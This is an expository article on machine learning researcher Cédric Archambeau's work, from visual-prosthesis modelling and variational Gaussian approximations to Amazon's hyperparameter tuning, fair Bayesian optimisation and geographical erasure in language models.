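# Cédric Archambeau: career and research, from probabilistic machine learning to Amazon and Helsing

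## Career in outline, and the early work in Louvain, London and Grenoble

Cédric Archambeau is a machine learning researcher who has worked mainly on probabilistic models, which attach a measure of uncertainty to their predictions. He completed his doctorate at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium in 2005. He then held research posts at University College London (UCL) and Xerox Research Centre Europe, before moving to Amazon and later to the defence-AI company Helsing. Lecture slides also list an address for him at the University of Southampton, probably from just before the London post. His early papers deal with a visual implant for the blind, the mathematics behind weather models and the prediction of text. They all address how to compute useful probabilities when the data are noisy or the exact calculation is infeasible.

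### Posterior distributions, variational inference and Gaussian processes

A probabilistic model contains quantities that nobody observes directly, such as the true state of the atmosphere between two weather readings. Before any data arrive, the modeller gives these unknowns a prior distribution. The posterior distribution consists of the probabilities that the model assigns to the same unknowns once the data are in. Bayes' rule connects the two:

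p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

Here θ stands for the unknowns and D for the data. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is how probable the data would be if θ were the truth. The denominator, p(D), is hard to compute because it is the sum of the numerator over every possible value of θ, and for most interesting models there is no formula for that sum.

Researchers can get round the obstacle by sampling. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw a long series of random values whose frequencies come to match the posterior, though the series may have to be very long. Variational inference turns the task into an optimisation problem instead: it replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. The University of Edinburgh's *Variational objectives and KL Divergence*, a set of course notes, lists the ingredients as a family of candidate distributions q and a cost function for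 the discrepancy between q and the target p. The usual cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which *Expectation Propagation performs a smoothed gradient descent* writes as

KL(q, p) = E_q[ log( q(θ) / p(θ) ) ]

where E_q means an average taken under q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. It becomes very large if q puts probability where p has almost none, while the penalty for missing part of p is milder. Variational answers therefore tend to be too narrow, and an example from Archambeau's own work appears below.

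A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. The modeller chooses a covariance function k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function values at inputs x and x′. For N inputs, the function values have a Gaussian prior with an N × N covariance matrix K, with entries K_ij = k(x_i, x_j). If each observation is a function value plus Gaussian noise, the posterior is also Gaussian and can be computed exactly. If the observations are counts or yes-or-no answers, this noise model does not apply and the posterior has to be approximated.

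### Louvain: predicting what a blind volunteer would see

Archambeau's doctoral research was part of OPTIVIP, a European project that aimed to restore partial sight by electrically stimulating the optic nerve. An earlier project, MIVIP, had produced a prototype and shown that stimulating the nerve was feasible. In the design, an artificial retina captures an image, a portable processor encodes it, and an antenna sends the signal through the skin to an implanted stimulator. The stimulator drives a cuff electrode that wraps around the optic nerve and has four contacts. Such a device can help only people whose optic nerve still works, such as many with retinitis pigmentosa, but it avoids the brain surgery that an implant in the visual cortex requires.

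When current passes through one contact, the volunteer perceives a spot of light, called a phosphene, in that contact's own region of the visual field. To build up a picture, engineers would need to know in advance where a given pulse makes a spot appear. Archambeau, Delbeke and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction of visual perceptions with artificial neural networks in a visual prosthesis*, tried to predict the spot's horizontal and vertical position from the amplitude of the current and the duration, number and frequency of the pulses. They expected very noisy data because the disease had probably damaged the nerve to an unknown degree, and because every measured position was one blind person's description of a subjective impression.

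They compared linear regression with two types of neural network. A multi-layer perceptron sums S-shaped functions of the inputs, and a radial basis function network sums bell-shaped ones. Each model had a "black-box" version, which used the four settings directly, and a "grey-box" version, which drew on physiology. Earlier experiments on the volunteer had yielded a formula for the weakest current that produces any phosphene at a given pulse duration, number and frequency. In the grey-box version, the researchers subtracted this threshold from the applied current and fed the network the difference.

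They trained a separate model for each contact and each direction. They used tenfold cross-validation, splitting the data into ten parts, training on nine and measuring the error on the tenth, until each part had been held out once. They repeated this 15 times with new random splits. Because phosphene descriptions were slow to collect, they set aside no final test data and used the same held-out parts both to choose the size of each network and to report its error. This usually makes results look slightly better than they are, though Archambeau and colleagues argued that the difference was small in practice.

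| Error in degrees of visual field, by contact | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the phosphenes themselves | 15.6 | 15.3 | 16.6 | 14.7 |
| Linear regression | 15.4 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 14.9 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 12.9 | 12.0 | 13.0 | 11.8 |
| Radial basis function network | 12.8 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 11.2 |
| Grey-box multi-layer perceptron | 12.7 | 12.3 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Grey-box radial basis function network | 13.0 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 11.4 |

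The first row gives the error from always guessing the average position. Linear regression hardly improved on that guess. The networks did better, and Archambeau and colleagues put the gain at roughly 25% and inferred that the underlying biological process is strongly non-linear. Averaged over the four contacts, the error from guessing the average is about 25% larger than the networks' error, so the networks reduced the error by about 20%. Compared with linear regression, they reduced it by 17 or 18%. The physiological formula made almost no difference.

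For the contact at 90°, vertical position was also much easier to predict than horizontal position. The black-box perceptron accounted for 64% of the variation in vertical position and 28% in horizontal position, while linear regression accounted for 26% of the vertical variation and almost none of the horizontal. An error of 12 degrees is still coarse for placing the dots of an image, and all the data came from one person. Jean Delbeke, a co-author and the project's neurophysiologist, later wrote about cuff electrodes in two blind volunteers in *Electrodes and Chronic Optic Nerve Stimulation* (2011).

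A companion study tried to identify which contact had caused which phosphene when several contacts fired together. In such cases, the volunteer usually sees as many phosphenes as there are active contacts. In *Classification of visual sensations generated electrically in the visual field*, Archambeau, Delbeke and Verleysen (2003) first estimated how each contact's phosphenes were spread over the visual field. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior probability of each contact for a new phosphene. With all four contacts active, the method assigned 55% of phosphenes correctly on average, compared with 25% for random guessing. With only the contacts at 90° and 270° active, it assigned 89% and 81% correctly.

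The limit came mostly from the overlap between the regions, which no classifier can remove, but the method of estimating the regions also mattered. A Parzen window estimate places a small bell curve on every data point, while a Gaussian mixture fits a handful of larger ones by repeated adjustment. With only around 500 points per contact, the mixtures often reached poor solutions and their error varied more from one split of the data to the next, so the simpler Parzen method was more reliable. The title of Archambeau's doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic models in noisy environments and their application to a visual prosthesis* (2005), reflects both this concern with models that stay reliable on scarce, noisy measurements and its application to the implant.

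### London: the variational Gaussian approximation

Archambeau had a UCL address by 2007, when he published on diffusion processes with Manfred Opper of the Technical University Berlin and others. *A Stochastic Memoizer for Sequence Data* (Wood, Archambeau and colleagues, 2009) lists him at UCL's Centre for Computational Statistics and Machine Learning. Neither paper gives his job title. The dates he joined and left UCL are unconfirmed, as is any honorary post there.

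Archambeau's undated slides, *Gaussian Process Approximations of Stochastic Differential Equations*, carry a Southampton address. They present preliminary results on a subject that he and the same collaborators covered in a 2007 paper with the same title, which suggests that Southampton came before London.

*The Variational Gaussian Approximation Revisited* (Opper and Archambeau, 2009) contains his best-known theoretical result from these years. It returned to the old idea of approximating a difficult posterior with a single multivariate Gaussian. Machine learning researchers had mostly preferred approximations that treat the unknowns as independent, because a full Gaussian has so many numbers to optimise. For N unknowns, it has N means and, because its covariance matrix is symmetric, N(N + 1)/2 distinct covariance entries. With 100 unknowns, there are 5,150 numbers to optimise.

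Opper and Archambeau showed that most of these numbers are not free parameters in a large class of models, those where the prior over the unknowns f is Gaussian and the likelihood factorises, meaning that each observation y_n depends only on its own unknown f_n. A Gaussian process with N independent observations meets both conditions.

The argument begins with the divergence KL(q, p) between the approximation q, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the true posterior. For a prior with mean zero and covariance K, writing out the divergence gives, up to a constant,

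½ tr(K⁻¹Σ) + ½ μᵀK⁻¹μ − ½ log|Σ| − Σₙ E_q[log p(yₙ | fₙ)]

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, |Σ| is a determinant, and Σₙ denotes a sum over the observations. The last term is the only one that involves the data. Each part of it is an average over a single unknown fₙ, and under q that unknown has a one-dimensional Gaussian distribution with mean μₙ and variance Σₙₙ. So the data touch the covariance matrix only through its diagonal.

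At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every entry of Σ must vanish. Off the diagonal the data term contributes nothing to that derivative. What remains is the condition

Σ⁻¹ = K⁻¹ + Λ

in which Λ is a diagonal matrix. The prior already fixes K, so the best covariance has only N unknown numbers, the diagonal entries of Λ. Setting the derivative with respect to the mean to zero gives μ = Kα, where α is a list of N numbers. Together they make 2N parameters, or 200 for N = 100. The reduction costs no accuracy, since the best of all possible Gaussians has this form anyway.

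Opper and Archambeau also discussed how the variational method relates to the older Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian at the peak of the posterior and matches the curvature there. Both methods build the covariance from a prior part and a diagonal. In Laplace's method, each diagonal entry comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood at the peak, while the variational method averages that curvature over q. The difference matters when the posterior is lopsided and its peak doesn't represent the rest of it well.

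Programmers could use the result almost directly. James Hensman and Alan Saul (2014) built it into the Gaussian process library GPy, storing one list of N values for the mean and another for the covariance. *Derivation of VGP equations* (Hensman, 2016) describes a version for another library, GPflow. This version squares the diagonal entries to keep them positive and rearranges the formulas to need only one matrix decomposition.

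The method still needs a lot of computation on large data sets, despite having fewer parameters, because the computer has to handle an N × N matrix and the work grows with the cube of N. In the talk *variational inference in Gaussian process models*, Hensman (2015) treated this as a separate problem, for which other researchers had developed "sparse" methods that summarise the data with a smaller set of points. Hensman credited Opper and Archambeau with the 2N parameter count, but noted that a rival method, expectation propagation, had done better than variational methods on classification problems. Hensman cited speed and the many kinds of observation it can handle as advantages of the variational approach.

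### Diffusion processes and the sequence memoizer

The work on diffusion processes applied Gaussian approximation to systems that change continuously in time. A stochastic differential equation describes such a system's motion as a drift, determined by the known physics, plus a random disturbance. Archambeau, Cornford and colleagues (2007) were motivated by numerical weather prediction, where a model's state may contain a million numbers and the disturbance represents processes missing from the model. The task is to infer the system's entire path through time, and the posterior over paths is not Gaussian if the drift is non-linear.

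In *Variational Inference for Diffusion Processes*, Archambeau, Opper and colleagues approximated the true process with a Gaussian process whose drift is linear at each moment but changes over time. The algorithm runs forward in time to compute means and covariances, then backward to account for the observations, and adjusts the linear drift after each pair of passes. The approximation must have the same random noise as the original process, because otherwise the divergence between the two is infinite.

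They tested the method on a particle in a "double well", which has two resting places between which the particle very rarely jumps. They chose a path with a jump in a window of about 8 time units, although the typical waiting time was 4,000. The method put the jump at the right moment after about 180 optimisation steps, while the Monte Carlo method used for comparison needed more than 100,000 sampled paths. It understated the uncertainty, as variational methods tend to do. It also overestimated the strength of the noise, at 0.72 instead of 0.5, though on a path without a jump the estimate was 0.46. The system had one dimension, which made it far simpler than a weather model, and Archambeau and colleagues left larger systems to future work.

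Archambeau's paper with Frank Wood, Jan Gasthaus, Lancelot James and Yee Whye Teh belongs to a different branch of Bayesian statistics. A language model predicts the next word from those before it. The standard models of the time, n-gram models, used only a fixed number of preceding words, because longer contexts occur too rarely to give reliable estimates. The paper's "sequence memoizer" removes this limit. It has a separate distribution over the next word for every possible context, however long, and a prior that ties each distribution to the one for the context one word shorter. Predictions for a long context that occurs only once can therefore use data from shorter contexts that occur often.

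As defined, the model has infinitely many distributions. For a training text of T words, only the contexts that occur in it matter, but their number grows with T squared, and it reached 8.2 × 10¹³ for a newspaper corpus of roughly 13 million words. Many of these contexts form unbranched chains, in which each has just one continuation. With a particular prior, a special case of the Pitman–Yor process, the contexts in the middle of a chain can be removed without approximation. If the two links around a removed context have "discount" parameters d₁ and d₂, a single link with discount d₁d₂ replaces them. The number of remaining contexts grows only in proportion to T.

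Wood and colleagues trained the model on 15 million words of Associated Press news text and tested it on another 1 million. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely candidates for the next word, so lower is better. The memoizer scored 96.9, about 5% better than the previous best of 101.9, which came from a model of the same family that used only the previous three words as context. Two neural network models had scored 109.0 and 112.1. Wood and colleagues called the language result secondary to the model itself. Two of the group, Gasthaus and Teh, soon extended the model in *Improvements to the Sequence Memoizer*, which allowed a wider range of parameter settings and reduced the memory needed.

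### Grenoble: text models at Xerox

By March 2011 Archambeau had moved to Xerox Research Centre Europe. He spoke at a workshop in Grenoble that month as a Xerox researcher, and his talk, *Variational Inference for Diffusion Processes* (Archambeau, 2011), was still about his joint work with Opper. The slides don't include his job title or start date. His Xerox colleague Guillaume Bouchard, in *Academic collaborations*, remembers him as "a close collaborator and manager" with whom he opened up several topics in text modelling. Bouchard also credits Archambeau's network of machine learning researchers with connecting the centre to universities, including UCL, Oxford and the École normale supérieure in Paris.

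The last of these links is visible in *Structured Penalties for Log-Linear Language Models* (Nelakanti, Archambeau and colleagues, 2013), a conference paper whose co-authors included Bouchard, Julien Mairal and Francis Bach, Bouchard's contact at the École normale. Its subject is close to that of the sequence memoizer, but the type of model is different. A log-linear language model scores each candidate for the next word with a weighted sum of features of the preceding text, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the features include long contexts, there can easily be more weights than the data can determine, so training adds a penalty for large weights to the measure of fit. The simplest penalties treat every weight separately, whereas a structured penalty takes account of relations among the features, such as the fact that a long context contains a shorter one. The prior serves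 this purpose in the memoizer.

Archambeau's other papers from 2011 to 2013 in the publication list *Cédric Archambeau* cover matrix factorisation, learning several related tasks at once, rankings, social tagging and a tool for moving information from email into wikis.

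## Automated model tuning at Amazon

Archambeau moved from Xerox to Amazon between 2013 and 2015. The exact date, his titles and the teams he led there are unconfirmed. *One-Pass Ranking Models for Low-Latency Product Recommendations* (2015), an early example of his work on retail problems, concerns models that learn in a single pass over the data and rank products with little delay. By December 2017 his affiliation was "Amazon, Berlin", as listed in *Multiple Adaptive Bayesian Linear Regression for Scalable Bayesian Optimization with Warm Start*, a workshop paper by Perrone, Jenatton and colleagues. *A simple transfer-learning extension of Hyperband* (2018), by Valkov, Jenatton and colleagues, lists him in Amazon Research and his three co-authors in the AI group of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing arm. From 2020 the tuning papers list him at AWS too.

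Those papers are about automating a chore that most users of machine learning face, the choice of hyperparameters.

### Why hyperparameters are hard to choose

A hyperparameter is a setting of a learning algorithm, such as its learning rate, that is chosen before training. Hyperparameters cannot simply be learned along with the model's weights. The Grenoble language models, for example, used a penalty on large weights. If the penalty's strength were also learned in training, the result would always be the weakest penalty allowed, because that fits the training data best. Instead, practitioners usually train the model with one group of settings, measure its error on separate validation data, and try again with another group.

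The choice of hyperparameters can decide which method appears best. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024), a monograph that Archambeau co-wrote, describes a 2015 experiment on classifying product reviews as positive or negative. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, reached 91.56% accuracy after careful tuning. Two convolutional neural networks, the leading method at the time, reached 91.58% and 92.22%. The monograph also describes how automatic tuning raised the Go program AlphaGo's win rate from 50% to 66.5% in games against itself.

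The simplest automatic method is grid search, which tries every combination from a list of values. Ten values for each of six hyperparameters would require a million training runs. Random search draws combinations at random and works better when only a few of the hyperparameters matter. If three of them matter and the good values fill half the range of each, a random draw has a one-in-eight chance of success. Franceschi and colleagues calculate that 23 draws then give a 95% chance of at least one good result. By the same calculation, six important hyperparameters would require 191 draws. Training a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on a small data set takes more than two hours on one of Amazon's cheaper graphics machines, so 191 runs in sequence would take over two weeks.

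### The Bayesian optimisation loop

Bayesian optimisation tries to use fewer runs by fitting a probabilistic model to past trials and using it to choose the next one. Let λ stand for a combination of hyperparameters and f(λ) for the validation error after training with it. The method starts with a few trials, often random ones, and fits a Gaussian process to their results. For any untried λ, the Gaussian process gives a posterior mean μ(λ), which estimates f(λ), and a standard deviation σ(λ), which is large far from past trials. An acquisition function combines the two into a score. The computer runs the candidate with the highest score, adds the result to the data, refits the model and repeats until the budget runs out.

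A common acquisition function is expected improvement. If β is the lowest error so far, it is the average amount by which a candidate would beat β, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

EI(λ) = E[ max(β − f(λ), 0) ] = σ(λ) [ ν Φ(ν) + φ(ν) ], where ν = (β − μ(λ)) / σ(λ)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and φ is its density.

In an example with invented numbers, the best error so far is 20%. Candidate A has a predicted error of 19% with a standard deviation of 1 point, so ν = 1 and the expected improvement is 1 × (0.841 + 0.242) = 1.08 points. Candidate B has a worse predicted error, 21%, but a standard deviation of 5 points, so ν = −0.2 and the expected improvement is 5 × (−0.084 + 0.391) = 1.53 points. The loop tries B first because B has a better chance of a large gain. If B performs badly, the uncertainty around it shrinks and A becomes the better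 choice.

### Learning from earlier tuning jobs

A company that tunes models every day builds up records of old trials, but the basic loop doesn't use them. A Gaussian process cannot easily handle so many records because its computing time grows with the cube of their number. Valerio Perrone, Rodolphe Jenatton, Matthias Seeger and Archambeau addressed this in the 2017 workshop paper and in a full conference paper, *Scalable Hyperparameter Transfer Learning* (2018).

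They replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network shared by all tuning jobs and a separate linear regression for each job. The network turns a combination of hyperparameters into 50 features. For job t, the model is

y_t = Φ_t w_t + noise

where y_t contains the results of the job's trials, Φ_t their features and w_t the job's own weights. A Gaussian prior on the weights keeps the posterior exact, which gives the acquisition function the mean and standard deviation it needs. The network learns its features by maximising the probability of the results from all jobs together, after averaging over the weights. Each job also has its own scale and noise level. With the number of features fixed, the cost grows only in proportion to the number of trials.

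The main experiment used public records from OpenML, a platform where researchers share machine learning results. For each of two algorithms, Perrone and colleagues took the 30 data sets with the most trials, treated one as new and trained the model on the other 29. The records covered about 65,000 trials of a support vector machine with four hyperparameters and 590,000 trials of XGBoost, a decision-tree method with ten hyperparameters. For both algorithms, the earlier records helped the search reach low errors sooner. On the support vector machine, each step of their search took 16.3 seconds, compared with 1,335.7 seconds for BOHAMIANN, a method based on Bayesian neural networks. Another method, DNGO, took more than four hours for one step and then crashed.

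The evidence for speed is stronger than the evidence for better settings. BOHAMIANN also gained a lot from the earlier records, and it required so much computation that it was limited to 50 steps instead of 200. On a small artificial problem, an ordinary Gaussian process with access to related jobs did slightly better than the new model. Results for a third algorithm, the random forest, were inconclusive. The trial results on the "new" data set were also predicted by a model fitted to old records rather than measured in fresh training runs. In the NIPS reviews of *Scalable Hyperparameter Transfer Learning* (2018), an anonymous referee called the work very original but noted that Bayesian linear regression is known to extrapolate poorly. Perrone and colleagues acknowledged that such models estimate uncertainty less realistically far from past trials, where the search relies on those estimates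 to decide whether to explore.

### Turning the method into a cloud service

SageMaker is the AWS service for training and running machine learning models. In December 2017, AWS added Automatic Model Tuning, which runs the tuning loop for customers. *Amazon SageMaker Automatic Model Tuning* (Perrone, Shen and colleagues, 2020) described its design. Archambeau was the last of the paper's 15 authors, who also included Seeger and Jenatton. The customer supplies a training program, the ranges to search and the measure to optimise. The service runs each trial as a separate training job and retries jobs that fail.

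The algorithm is the standard loop with a Gaussian process and expected improvement, and most of the new work went into making it reliable without an expert. A Gaussian process has its own parameters, such as how quickly the error varies along each hyperparameter. With only a few trials, the single best-fitting set of parameters can be badly wrong, so the service averages over ten plausible sets. When several machines work in parallel, the service updates the model and starts a new trial as soon as any trial ends, steering away from settings already running.

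Customers can choose to search a hyperparameter on a logarithmic scale, because an even search of a wide range rarely tries small values. In a range from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁹, for example, 99% of the range lies above 10⁷. This option led to an unexpected failure when a customer searched a range that included zero and then reused the results in a job with a logarithmic scale, because zero has no logarithm.

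Perrone, Shen and colleagues tuned two penalty settings of XGBoost on marketing data and repeated the search with 50 random seeds. Bayesian optimisation beat random search on average at every number of trials. They also tuned an image classifier to test "warm start", which passes the results of old jobs to a new one. The first job reached an accuracy of 0.33, a second that built on it reached 0.47, and a third reached 0.52. These figures don't isolate the benefit of warm start, because the later jobs added more trials and the third also used altered copies of the training images. A fairer comparison would have given a job without warm start the same total number of trials.

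An outside survey, *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020), called ease of use the service's most attractive feature and compared it with Google's Vizier. It noted that the only built-in search methods were random search and Bayesian optimisation, though users could add their own.

### Stopping weak trials early

The main limit of this approach is that each trial is a full training run. The usual remedy is to monitor each trial and stop it early if it looks weak. SageMaker uses a median rule, which stops a trial if its result at a given point in training is worse than the median of earlier trials at the same point. Some settings start slowly and finish well, so the service waits for a minimum amount of training before applying the rule. In an experiment on a large news-event data set, with 100 settings per job and ten repeats, early stopping reached a similar error in less time. The rule also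 did at least as well as more complex models that predicted the final result.

Successive halving is more aggressive. It gives many settings a small training budget, keeps the best fraction, gives those a larger budget, and repeats. For example, it might train 27 settings for one epoch (a pass through the data), the best nine for three epochs, the best three for nine and the last one for 27. Even if every stage restarts training from scratch, this takes 108 epochs, compared with 729 for training all 27 settings in full. However, the early ranking may be misleading. Hyperband reduces this risk by running several versions with different starting budgets, and ASHA, an asynchronous version of successive halving, promotes good settings immediately so that no machine sits idle.

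All three methods choose settings at random. Valkov and colleagues replaced Hyperband's random choices with a model that learns from earlier jobs. Aaron Klein, Archambeau, Seeger and others combined ASHA with a Gaussian process in MOBSTER (2020), which often saved up to half of the resources ASHA used, according to Perrone, Shen and colleagues.

### Syne Tune and the comparison of tuners

Claims like this are hard to check if each method comes with its own software. In November 2021, AWS released Syne Tune, an open-source library for running and comparing tuners (*General Availability of Syne Tune, an open-source library*, 2021). In *Syne Tune* (2022), Salinas, Seeger and colleagues, including Klein, Perrone and Archambeau, separated the algorithm that picks and stops trials from the backend that runs them. Researchers can therefore test different algorithms under the same conditions, on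 one machine, in the cloud or in simulation.

The simulation uses published tables of other researchers' training runs. It looks up each result instead of training a network, and advances an artificial clock by the time the training took. One experiment that would have lasted 6.25 hours finished in about 17 seconds, with almost the same results. Comparisons are therefore quick enough to repeat many times, which matters because the result of a single tuning run depends heavily on luck.

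Salinas and colleagues compared 13 methods on 12 problems from three collections of such tables, with four simulated machines and 30 repeats. The table below shows average ranks for five of the methods, scaled so that lower is better.

| Method | FCNet | NAS201 | LCBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
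| ASHA (random choice, early stopping) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| MOBSTER (Gaussian process, early stopping) | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| ASHA-CTS (early stopping, data from related tasks) | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Early stopping helped more than the Gaussian process. On NAS201, a collection of neural network designs for image recognition, ordinary Bayesian optimisation barely beat random search. Adding a Gaussian process to ASHA helped clearly only on FCNet, a much weaker result than a saving of half the resources would suggest. The largest gain came from data on related tasks, which only the transfer methods could use. Salinas and colleagues warned that their set-up favoured ASHA because starting a trial took almost no time. On a real cluster, where machines take time to start, launching many random trials and stopping most of them is more wasteful. They also worried that the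 library could encourage researchers to rely too much on tables, which tend to be smaller and less varied than real problems.

Syne Tune can also handle several goals or constraints on the result, such as fairness. In one demonstration, it tuned a language model's settings together with the type of cloud machine, trading off error against response time. The library kept growing after the paper. Its documentation lists more than 20 tuning methods, and Amazon's project page names 25 contributors.

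One of them is Giovanni Zappella, who developed the RUSH method with David Salinas and Archambeau. RUSH starts with the best settings from earlier tasks and drops any new setting that fails to beat them. It did better than ASHA on average (0.37 against 0.46) but worse on FCNet (0.57 against 0.47). The same three hold a patent on "resource-efficient techniques for repeated hyper-parameter optimization", issued in June 2025. Patent Leaderboard's *Cedric Philippe Archambeau* lists 13 Amazon patents in all, including one from December 2024 on tuning under operational constraints, with Zappella, Perrone, Jenatton, Seeger and Iaroslav Shcherbatyi. Archambeau and Zappella also worked on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as new data arrive, and share a 2025 patent with Lukas Balles on detecting and correcting shifts in data.

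### The method in the age of large models

The monograph, published in 2025 after a 2024 preprint, reunited Archambeau, by then at Helsing, with Perrone, Klein and Seeger. Franceschi and colleagues describe hyperparameter optimisation as a fairly mature field with established algorithms and industrial software. They still regard Bayesian optimisation as a way to find good settings in few trials, but recommend models other than the Gaussian process when there are thousands of trials or many settings that aren't plain numbers. They also ask researchers to publish the tuning method, the computing budget and the ranges they searched, since a new algorithm may look better than an old one only because its inventors tuned it more thoroughly.

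Some problems lack a good measure to optimise. In anomaly detection, for instance, there are often no labelled examples for checking whether the model has found the right outliers.

Large language models present a different obstacle, because even methods that stop weak trials early need at least a few complete training runs, which Franceschi and colleagues consider infeasible at this scale. They point to research that tunes a small model and transfers its settings to a large one. The best learning rate normally changes as a network grows, but it stays roughly the same if engineers rescale the network's parameters in the right way, so they can find it on the small model with little compute. Franceschi and colleagues consider this work promising but still mostly theoretical, and most of the results concern wider rather than deeper networks.

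## Fairness, explanation and uncertainty research at Amazon

The tuning methods above mostly aim at accuracy, speed or cost. From 2020, Archambeau also co-wrote papers on other properties of a model, mainly whether it treats groups of people equally and whether anyone can explain its output. Michele Donini, who later had a Helsing affiliation too, co-wrote all four main papers. Muhammad Bilal Zafar and Krishnaram Kenthapadi co-wrote the two that appeared at conferences in 2021, and Luca Franceschi led the 2024 paper.

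### A fairness constraint in the tuning loop

A fairness constraint is a limit on how far a model's decisions or errors may differ between groups of people. One version, statistical parity, compares how often each group receives a positive decision, such as a loan. If Ŷ is the model's decision and S marks the person's group, the constraint is

|P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)| ≤ ε

With ε = 0.05, a lender that approves 40% of one group must approve between 35% and 45% of the other. Another version, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among people whose true outcome is positive, such as those who would repay.

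Most methods for enforcing such a limit alter the training data, the training algorithm or the final decisions. A change to one training algorithm often doesn't carry over to another, and a method that adjusts final decisions may need to know each applicant's group. In *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020) tested whether tuning ordinary hyperparameters could enforce the limit instead.

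Their method, FairBO, adds a second Gaussian process to the Bayesian optimisation loop. The first predicts the validation error of an untried combination of hyperparameters λ, and the second predicts the gap between the groups, c(λ). The search picks the combination with the highest value of

EI(λ) × P(c(λ) ≤ ε)

This is the expected improvement over the best setting that has met the constraint so far, multiplied by the probability that the constraint holds. Until the search finds such a setting, it ignores accuracy and tries whatever is most likely to be fair.

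In the earlier example, candidates A and B had expected improvements of 1.08 and 1.53 points, so the ordinary loop chose B. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the second Gaussian process predicts a gap of 0.03 for A and 0.07 for B, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The constraint holds with probability 0.84 for A and 0.16 for B. The scores become 0.91 and 0.24, so the search tries A first.

Perrone and colleagues used three standard data sets. In Adult, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and in German Credit, whether someone is a good credit risk. The groups compared in both are men and women. In COMPAS, the task is to predict reoffending, and the groups are white people and everyone else. Random trials on COMPAS showed that a model's settings affect both its accuracy and its unfairness. One random forest had an accuracy of 0.69 and an unfairness of 0.13, while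 another had 0.67 and 0.04.

FairBO found its best fair random forest five times faster than random search on Adult with a limit of 0.05. In an example run, ordinary Bayesian optimisation kept returning to accurate but unfair settings and never found a fair model. The next comparison used linear models, a limit of 0.1 and 100 trials per method.

| Validation error of the best fair model | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
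|---|---|---|---|
| FERM (constraint in training) | 16.4% | 18.5% | 28.5% |
| Zafar's method (constraint in training) | 18.7% | 27.2% | 41.1% |
| Adversarial debiasing (constraint in training) | 23.7% | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| FERM pre-processing (altered data) | 22.8% | 23.1% | 34.3% |
| SMOTE (rebalanced data) | 17.8% | 20.6% | 32.1% |
| FairBO (hyperparameters only) | 17.5% | 19.6% | 30.7% |

FERM, an earlier method by Donini and others, was the most accurate, but it works only for certain models. FairBO beat all the other methods, including an earlier one by Zafar. Adversarial debiasing did no better on Adult than always guessing the more common outcome, which gives an error of about 23.7%. As in the phosphene study, the same held-out data were used to choose the settings and compute the scores, so the reported errors and fairness gaps are probably slightly too low.

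The hyperparameters that most affected fairness were those that keep a model simple, such as the depth of a decision tree or the penalty on large weights. A stronger penalty shrinks the weight on a person's group and on anything that correlates with it. In the extreme case, all the weights go to zero and the model gives everyone the same answer. Such a model meets every common definition of fairness but is useless, so the search also has to consider accuracy.

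Perrone and colleagues claim only that FairBO can enforce a definition of fairness once somebody has chosen one, not that choosing a model's settings can repair biased data. Accuracy and equal opportunity are both measured against the recorded outcomes, so a model can satisfy the constraint while reproducing any bias in the records. The common definitions of fairness conflict, and the researchers wrote that the choice "cannot be delegated to an automatic agent". They used COMPAS because it is a popular benchmark, and added that they did not want to suggest that a statistical criterion alone could make the prediction of reoffending fair.

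A survey, *Recent Advances in Bayesian Optimization* (2022), criticised FairBO for handling only one definition of fairness. This is inaccurate, because one of the experiments on the Adult dataset imposed three fairness limits at once, which reduced accuracy relatively little. The survey also argued that users must choose the definition in advance, which Perrone and colleagues had already accepted.

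Later evidence is mixed on FairBO's central idea, that tuning a model's settings can make it fairer. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), a study that used over 10,000 GPU hours, found that training choices such as the optimiser consistently affect the balance between fairness and performance. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) found evidence against the idea for models trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to protect individuals' data. Settings that gave these models similar performance also gave them similar fairness, so a search like FairBO would have little room to improve fairness without reducing performance.

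Perrone and colleagues had also found better fair models by using FairBO to tune other fairness methods. In *Where to Intervene?* (2026), tuning each such method over a grid of 25 combinations changed the results only slightly. That experiment kept the fairness limits fixed and used synthetic private data, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding, but it suggests that the gain from tuning depends on the method and the data.

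### Countries that language models under-mention

These constraints apply to models that make a decision about each person. A language model that writes free text makes no such decision, but it can still underrepresent people by rarely mentioning them. Schwöbel, Golebiowski, Donini, Archambeau and Danish Pruthi measured this for countries in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (2023). Archambeau did the work at Amazon, although the paper lists him at Helsing.

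They gave a model a prompt such as "I live in" and calculated the probability that it would continue with each of 127 countries. They compared this with each country's share of English speakers, since the models had trained on English text. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for country i and tᵢ the country's actual share. A country counts as erased if tᵢ is more than three times pᵢ, and the total erasure is

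ER = Σ tᵢ log(tᵢ / pᵢ)

where the sum runs over the erased countries only. A country with 6% of the speakers and 1% of the model's probability, for example, adds 0.06 × log 6, or about 0.11. The ratio makes the measure sensitive to small countries, while the weight tᵢ gives more importance to errors that affect many people. Without the restriction to erased countries, the sum would be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The threshold of three is a mathematical convenience, the whole number at which the two quantities were closest.

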